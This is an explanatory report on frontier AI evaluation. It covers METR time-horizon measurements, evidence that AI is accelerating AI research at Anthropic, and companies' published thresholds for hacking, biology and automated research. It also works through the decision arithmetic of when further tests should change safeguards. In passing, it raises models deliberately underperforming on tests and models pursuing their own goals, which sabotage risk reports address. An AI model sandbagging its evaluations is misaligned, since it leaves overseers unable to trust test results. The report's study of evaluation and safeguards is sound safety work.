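| 16 hours | 14% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 24 minutes, so this model's 80% time horizon is a fifth of its 50% time horizon.

A two-hour time horizon at 50% success describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people, and not how long a model can work alone, as people often assume. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. A step of the kind it never solves could stop a whole research project, just as it could stop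 a long attack.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In 2025, METR estimated time horizons in other domains and found similar exponential growth in many of them, but the time horizons themselves differed by orders of magnitude. They were much shorter for computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs through the screen, than for software. The 2025 time horizons are long out of date, but METR still expects them to vary this widely across economically valuable tasks.

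Suppose a model's time horizon is 50 times shorter in one domain than in software, and both double every 3.6 months. The weaker domain is 5.6 doublings behind and will take about 20 months to reach today's software time horizon. An official who knows how fast a capability is growing, but not its current level, could be wrong by more than a year and a half about when it will become dangerous.

The shared growth rate would be consistent with either a deep or a contingent link between abilities. The different levels of ability are a reason to test each kind of work separately. AI research includes several kinds of work, and models may well be furthest ahead at software.

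### METR's results in November 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year, had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, as discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached 27 hours, or more than three working days, by November 2026. They estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year.

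METR had to add harder tasks to measure these models, because it considered any result above 16 hours on the previous set unreliable. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

Kinniment and colleagues also found progress on tasks that are hard to score, but from a much lower level. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is AI research, so the failure to produce useful ones is more direct evidence about automating that research than another coding success would be. But a count of useful evaluations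 could stay at zero for a year while successive models' designs steadily improved, because none was yet good enough to use.

### How precise the hours are

METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in its January 2026 set, and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is too wide to show whether the model could do work that takes a person most of a day or more than a working week.

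METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. If the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every time horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise time horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the time horizons by the same amount leaves their growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate, which could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data.

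In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step. Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time people need, without assuming a straight line. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend less impressive. It matters less for today's models, because the relationship was close to a straight line above 30 minutes, but it may not stay straight for tasks lasting weeks.

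### Tests on real work

Other critics object to what people infer from the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that posts sharing it often suggest that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR agrees that this inference is wrong, and says that even an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs, because its tasks are "cleaner" than most work and the people it times are new to each task. A two-hour task would take a new employee or contractor two hours, but someone who knew the project might need much less. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

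METR's best-known evidence of this gap is a randomised trial from early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and banned on others. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models were far weaker than today's. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but it had trouble measuring by how much because many no longer wanted to work without AI. The first trial still shows that people can be badly wrong about whether AI is helping them.

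*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are almost tied on Epoch's general index, but against the employee standard GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

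Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, which fits METR's warning about how to interpret its hour figures. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could be a serious bottleneck, because a model gains little from trying again if it can't tell which attempt was best. Epoch's staff study AI but don't build frontier models, so the scores may not apply exactly to a developer's research.

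In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. But according to figures OpenAI published from its own research organisation, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

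*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), which suggests that even "software" is not a single skill.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizon greatly exaggerates what models can do. Naam estimated 80% time horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models from their scores on Epoch's index, then compared them with data on real work at the two companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. From Naam's numbers, the time horizons on real work come out to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

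The gap is probably much smaller at 50% success. If OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks alone, their 50% time horizon on real work must be around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the models differ and researchers choose which tasks to hand over.

An 80% time horizon is also very sensitive to the share of tasks that nobody could complete, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of researchers' requests are impossible as stated, a model has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On the curve in the table above, this shortens the 80% time horizon by a factor of five but the 50% time horizon by only a third. If 19% of requests were impossible, the 80% time horizon would shrink by a factor of about 32, which is almost the whole gap that Naam found at OpenAI. At 20%, a model would have to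 succeed at every possible request, and on this curve no model does that at any realistic task length.

Naam's ratios are therefore a poor measure of how much less able the models are on real work. But the agents' unreliability is still an obstacle to automation, whatever its cause. A human researcher would notice that a request was impossible and change the plan, and a model working alone would have to do the same.

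### Measuring the acceleration at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to check whether research has sped up. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

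The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because the index had understated the company's earlier models or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

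Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of it. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace rose to only 1.4 times the old one, the lower figure, the same split means AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

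Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR disclosed the removal and said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The assessment also shares a weakness with the tests it might be used to check, because its index consists of benchmark scores and so shows faster improvement only on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at checkable work without getting better any faster at choosing what to research. The evidence that AI caused the change is more relevant to automation, since models can only speed up a company's progress by doing useful work there. However, that evidence depends on METR's judgement and on material the public can't see.

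OpenAI has released the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, a measure that doesn't depend on a choice of benchmark tasks. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Log-perplexity alone doesn't show how much of the acceleration, if any, came from AI assistance rather than from more computing power or more code in the training data.

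### Whether the task scores gave warning

Time horizons have also grown faster. METR originally estimated that they doubled about every seven months, and they now double every 3.6 months, about 1.9 times as fast. That matches the central estimate for Anthropic, but the agreement is weak evidence because both measures rely on checkable tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links an earlier acceleration to the first reasoning models, released in 2024, when AI could have done little of the research. Scores can therefore rise faster for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

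People who followed the scores closely expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic came closer, estimating at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR published. Anthropic had access to its unreleased models, while the scores of public models alone could be read as steady progress with one jump at Mythos.

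How much models speed up research depends on the share of the work they can do, so a time horizon doesn't determine the speedup, even with every score available. If models do a share f of the work s times as fast as people, and people do the rest at the old speed, research as a whole goes 1 / (1 − f + f/s) times as fast.

| Share of the work that models do | Models 10 times as fast | Models 100 times as fast |
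|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 |

When models do half the work, making them ten times faster at it hardly changes the overall speed of research, but raising their share to 80% roughly doubles it. Better scores on the kinds of software task that models already handle may therefore do little to speed up research, while a small improvement in judgement could speed it up a great deal if it let models take over another phase. The formula leaves out factors such as the time spent waiting for experiments to run. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate, and possibly computing power, to become the main limits.

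The table also shows why lacking one research skill doesn't make a model safe. A model that can't choose good research questions couldn't run a laboratory alone, but researchers can choose the questions and leave much of the rest to it. METR (2026) objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also thought the company's staff survey was poor evidence, partly because its own earlier research had shown how unreliable such answers can be. A test of whether a model can do all of the research itself would have missed the acceleration that METR later found.

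METR is now trying to measure directly how much AI speeds up researchers. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Unlike a survey, the method doesn't depend on what people believe about their own speed, and it includes whatever the person adds to the model's work. But METR has tried it on only one task, and a computer can check the result of that task by timing the script.

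## How much detail a threshold decision needs

After testing a model's hacking, biology or research skills, a developer has to decide whether the results call for stronger safeguards. The detail these tests need depends on how the developer has worded its thresholds and whether a different result would change what it does.

The three leading developers all publish thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July.

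### Thresholds on capability and on harm

OpenAI defines its hacking thresholds by what a model can do. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches the "Critical" level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. A model can also reach either level through skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

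Google defines its hacking threshold by consequences, so a model reaches it by helping attackers enough to cause severe additional expected harm. Expected harm is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probability, so a one-in-ten chance of $10 billion in damage counts as $1 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, notes that Google measures the help against a world without generative AI. A new model can therefore reach the threshold even if it helps attackers no more than last year's model did.

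Anthropic dropped hacking from its policy in February 2026. Its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons describe capabilities, while one of its tests for automated AI research is about the pace of progress.

| Threshold | What the model must do | What testers have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "High", hacking | Automate complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Whether success in a simulation carries over to real, defended networks |
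| Google, hacking | Help attackers enough to add severe expected harm | How many people would attack, how often they would succeed with and without AI, and how much damage they would do |
| Anthropic, novel biological or chemical weapons | Replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Whether a lack of experts is what holds such teams back, and whether the model is as useful as one |
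| Anthropic, AI research | Double the pace of AI progress | How fast progress would have been without AI |

Google's wording requires more guesses about the world than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's requires some too. Someone at OpenAI had to judge how much harm attackers could do with a model at the "High" level before deciding that the level called for safeguards. If getting paid is harder for criminals than breaking in, a model that automates break-ins might reach OpenAI's threshold but add little harm.

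Sometimes a threshold is worded too vaguely for any test to show whether a model has crossed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the "High" level for hacking on these grounds, and adds that models might help human hackers enormously before they automate anything. Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for novel weapons, which until May 2026 covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. According to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already did this on a literal reading, but said that the literal reading didn't match the risk it was worried about. Testing models on more biology questions would not have resolved this, because the problem was the word "significantly". Anthropic has since replaced that wording with the comparison to a specialist.

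Different wordings can also lead companies to treat similar models differently. In April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" for hacking, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview was at least as good at attacking simulated networks, but Anthropic had no hacking threshold. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, but outsiders could not check that decision against a published trigger.

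### Putting test scores into a harm estimate

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds, or floors, that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. For hacking and biology, they start from expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the total across all types of attack with AI, minus the total without it. Test scores enter the calculation through P.

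Anterola and colleagues assume that, without AI, large companies face 50,000 ransomware attempts a year, half of which succeed and do $4 million of damage each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that public access to Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts. They give these attempts a 60% chance of success because the model completed AISI's cyber range The Last Ones in six of ten runs. The additional harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

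This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. When Anterola and colleagues multiply estimates for the separate stages of such an attack, they get a success rate of 8.4% instead of 60%, which would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. But the $12 billion estimate assumes that AI doesn't help with the original 50,000 attempts. If AI raised their success rate from 50% to 60%, the additional harm would be $32 billion.

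Anterola and colleagues put the total damage from ten types of attack at $67.9 billion a year. They compare this with $1 billion, the damage at which a single incident counts as catastrophic under California law, but about $50 billion of their total comes from many small, simple crimes such as phishing. On their assumptions, the total would include that $50 billion even if the model had never completed the range.

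The dollar figures therefore can't justify starting safeguards at the first completed attack, where Anterola and colleagues set their floor. Their separate reason is that no model released before 2026 had completed The Last Ones, so a first completion marks a real change in what models can do.

Under their proposal, a model needs stronger safeguards once its completion rate, measured with a fixed setup and a budget of 100 million tokens, is distinguishable from zero. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't trigger the safeguards, but with the type of interval they chose, a single completion is always enough. For example, one success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

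A more serious problem is that ten runs may be too few. A model that completes the range 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten. Testers would need about 45 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one completion.

Anterola and colleagues could propose this floor because The Last Ones covers a whole attack, AISI had used it on successive models, and the models had not yet mastered it. Estimates of real losses from cybercrime also gave them a rough starting point, though the 90% interval for annual losses runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The leading models have since passed the floor, so it can no longer distinguish between them. The higher levels that Anterola and colleagues describe, such as breaking into hardened targets without help, now matter more.

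### Why biology has no floor and AI research has a different kind

Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of attempts, success rates or harm against real cases. Biology also lacks an equivalent of The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages and find that the established benchmarks mostly cover planning and part of design, and barely cover the stages that depend on materials and hands-on skill.

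If every stage of an attack is necessary, raising the chance that planning succeeds from 50% to 100% only doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, and that chance remains tiny if the physical stages nearly always fail. But an attacker may have more than one way through a stage. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. An evaluator who considered only one route would underestimate that chance by almost half.

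Anterola and colleagues conclude that a floor for biology would need experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each physical stage. No one has published a set of estimates that covers every stage and that several companies accept. Such estimates would still be opinions about attacks that have never happened, so they could make a threshold more consistent without showing that it was set at the right level.

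For AI research, they don't estimate harm, because automated research has no precedent and could worsen many dangers rather than lead to a single one. Instead, they propose a floor based on the rate of progress. A company crosses it if its models improve at five times the earlier trend for at least three months, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The trend has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. If the company kept updating it, a steady acceleration would raise the trend too and might never count as a break from it.

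Anthropic's own version of the index rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview, 134 days later. That is 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the trend of 16.4 between two earlier models. This multiple is well below the floor.

The figure of five comes from OpenAI's framework. Anterola and colleagues chose it because five times the usual pace for three months gives one extra year of progress, (5 − 1) × ¼, the same as Anthropic's doubling gives in a year, (2 − 1) × 1. But a company could progress at double the old pace for a decade without crossing a floor set at five times. METR's estimate for Anthropic was roughly double, and Anthropic has since decided that it meets its own threshold. A floor that every company can accept may be too high to give much warning.

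The floor also applies whether or not AI caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress may warrant safeguards either way, because it leaves less time to prepare for every other danger. Ignoring the cause makes the threshold much easier to apply than Anthropic's, which requires testers to estimate what would have happened without AI.

### When another test could change the decision

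In the opening example, a model that passed the narrow test had a 20% chance of having the dangerous capability. Suppose a miss, which leaves a dangerous model without extra safeguards, is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which restricts a safe one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 20p without safeguards and 1 − p with them. The two are equal when p is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The developer should add safeguards when p is above that threshold, as it is here at 20%.

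The developer could then run an end-to-end test. Suppose 70% of capable models pass it, and 2% of the others. Of the 450 models that passed the narrow test, 90 were capable. Of these, 63 also pass the end-to-end test, along with about seven of the other 360, so a pass raises the probability that a model is capable to about 90%. The models that fail include 27 capable ones and about 353 others, so a failure lowers the probability to about 7%.

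| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Safeguards due above | After a pass (90%) | After a failure (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 4.8% | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |
| 5 to 1 | 16.7% | Add safeguards | Don't add them |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whatever the end-to-end test shows, so the test can't affect the decision. If a miss is five times as bad, the result can change what the developer should do. Without the end-to-end test, the developer would restrict every model that passed the narrow test, and 80% of those restrictions would be false alarms. With it, 1.6% of these models would be false alarms and 6% would be misses. The average loss per model would fall from 0.80 of a false alarm to about 0.32, so the test is worth running if it costs less than 0.48 of a false alarm.

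Finer testing is therefore worth doing only when it could change what the developer does. At 20 to 1, failing an end-to-end test could clear a model only if more than about 80% of capable models passed it. Better prompting, more attempts and larger budgets might raise the pass rate that far, but dividing the same capability into more sub-skills probably would not.

If a miss could mean a pandemic, weighting it 20 times as heavily as a false alarm is probably still too little. At 1,000 times, a model needs safeguards if its chance of being dangerous is above 0.1%. Even a model that failed both tests would need them, because its chance of being dangerous would still be about 0.6%.

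These figures assume that once we know whether a model has the capability, its result on the narrow test does not help predict its result on the end-to-end test. This is probably not quite true, because even among capable models, those that are better at puzzles will tend to be better at complete attacks.

In the most extreme case, every model that passes the end-to-end test has also passed the narrow one. Passing both then gives a probability of 80%, and passing the narrow test but failing the end-to-end test gives 5.5%. Neither decision in the table changes, although the 20-to-1 case becomes close.

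The assumption matters more for a model that fails both tests. In the extreme case, its probability of being dangerous is 1.8% instead of 0.6%, because the second failure could be predicted from the failure on the narrow test. If poor prompting or deliberate underperformance caused both failures, testers should not count them as separate pieces of evidence.

### The case against coarse triggers

This reasoning seems to support crude tests and early restrictions, which also have drawbacks. At 20 to 1, the developer restricts all 450 models that passed the narrow test, including 360 that are safe.

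In hacking, unnecessary restrictions can also weaken defence. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and that the company is still trying to reduce false positives for people writing secure code. If defenders can't use a model to find flaws that attackers find by other means, a false alarm does much more harm than lost sales. The true ratio might then be nearer to 5 to 1, and a detailed test would be worth running.

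A coarse trigger also doesn't show which safeguard is needed. If a model helps beginners make a known weapon, its developer needs to filter requests from ordinary users. If a model can automate AI research, the developer may worry more about theft or misuse by its own staff. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work as one response to automated research, but these logs would not help stop a customer from getting help with a weapon.

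The choice of safeguard can matter more than the precise level of capability. Under Anterola and colleagues' central assumptions, filtering requests to a public version of Mythos Preview would reduce the additional harm from $67.9 billion a year to $39.3 billion, while limiting access to vetted users would reduce it to $0.3 billion. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. These figures depend on guesses about how well each safeguard works, so measuring how often attackers get past identity checks and filters might improve the decision more than another hacking test.

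How much harm the safeguards prevent could also change whether the hacking test is worth running. The two-test example assumed that the developer's safeguards prevent all the harm from a dangerous model. If they prevented only half of it, the probability at which they are due would rise from 4.8% to 9.1% at a cost ratio of 20 to 1. A failure on the end-to-end test, which leaves a probability of 7%, would then change the decision because 7% is below the new threshold.

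These objections are good reasons to test in more detail, but not to leave a model unrestricted in the meantime. A developer can apply broad safeguards after a coarse trigger and relax them as it learns which are unnecessary, which is less risky than releasing first and restricting later. Anthropic has moved in this direction by offering security professionals three levels of access, with fewer blocks for those who qualify.

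### Ruling a danger out, preparing for it and choosing safeguards

Testers can rule out a danger by showing that a model clearly fails at one necessary skill, so they need a very reliable test more than a detailed one. Ruling a danger out becomes harder as models pass more of the component tests. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to set out the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already decided to publish a sabotage risk report whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so that decision no longer required a precise answer. OpenAI took a similar approach to biology in 2025, when it treated GPT-5 as "High" without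 definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

Starting to prepare requires less certainty than imposing restrictions, because unnecessary preparation usually does less harm. Suppose it does a tenth as much harm, and being unprepared is as bad as a miss. The ratio of 20 to 1 then becomes 200 to 1, and preparation is justified when the probability of dangerous capability is above 0.5%. A rising general index may be enough evidence for that. A low score on a precursor test is a poor reason to wait, given how often Apollo's warning thresholds failed.

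Developers already prepare before their models reach a threshold. OpenAI strengthened safeguards and expanded testing in June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level for biology. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each of its critical levels, so that it knows when a model may soon reach that level. In April 2026, it added "tracked" levels, with proportionate safeguards, for capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm.

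Choosing safeguards takes the most detail. The developer has to know which users the model helps, which steps it helps with, and whether those users could get the same help elsewhere. For example, if writing exploits is the bottleneck in an attack, a filter that blocks requests for exploits might stop many attackers while letting defenders search for flaws. The developer would still have to check for attack routes that need no exploit before relying on that filter.

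### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap between the score at which a developer acts and the score at which it thinks the danger begins. The margin has to cover errors in the test, plus any gains in capability before the next test and while the developer builds safeguards.

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and that safeguards take three months to build. If the developer tests every six months, a new model could cross the threshold for starting that work just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. Time horizons could therefore grow for nine months before the safeguards were ready. If time horizons double every d months, the threshold has to be 40 / 2^(9/d) hours.

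| Time horizons double every | Developer tests every | Growth before safeguards are ready | Developer has to act at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | 2.4 times | 16 hours |
| 3.6 months | 6 months | 5.7 times | 7 hours |
| 3.6 months | 1 month | 2.2 times | 19 hours |

A margin that was wide enough when time horizons doubled every seven months would now be much too narrow. Testing more often makes up for this, so a crude test that a developer can run every month may be safer than a detailed one it can run only twice a year. If the true time horizon could be twice the measured one, the developer would also have to halve every figure in the last column.

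The table assumes smooth growth, but in hacking, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. To allow for a jump of that size at the current pace, a developer that tested every six months would have to set its threshold at less than two hours, which the leading models passed long ago. Almost every new model would trigger a threshold that low, so preparing safeguards in advance is a better protection against jumps.

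Developers have struggled to measure their safety margins. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in training scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. In six months, time horizons grow to 1.8 times their length if they double every seven months, and to 3.2 times if they double every 3.6 months.

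Google sets its alert thresholds only "marginally below" its critical levels, according to Rijo. Whether that gap is wide enough depends on how much a model can improve before the next assessment, so the gap should widen when progress speeds up. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

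Anthropic's threshold for AI research applies if the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how this worked in November 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic said it didn't think Claude Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

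The decision may still have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise it, long enough for time horizons to double at the current pace.
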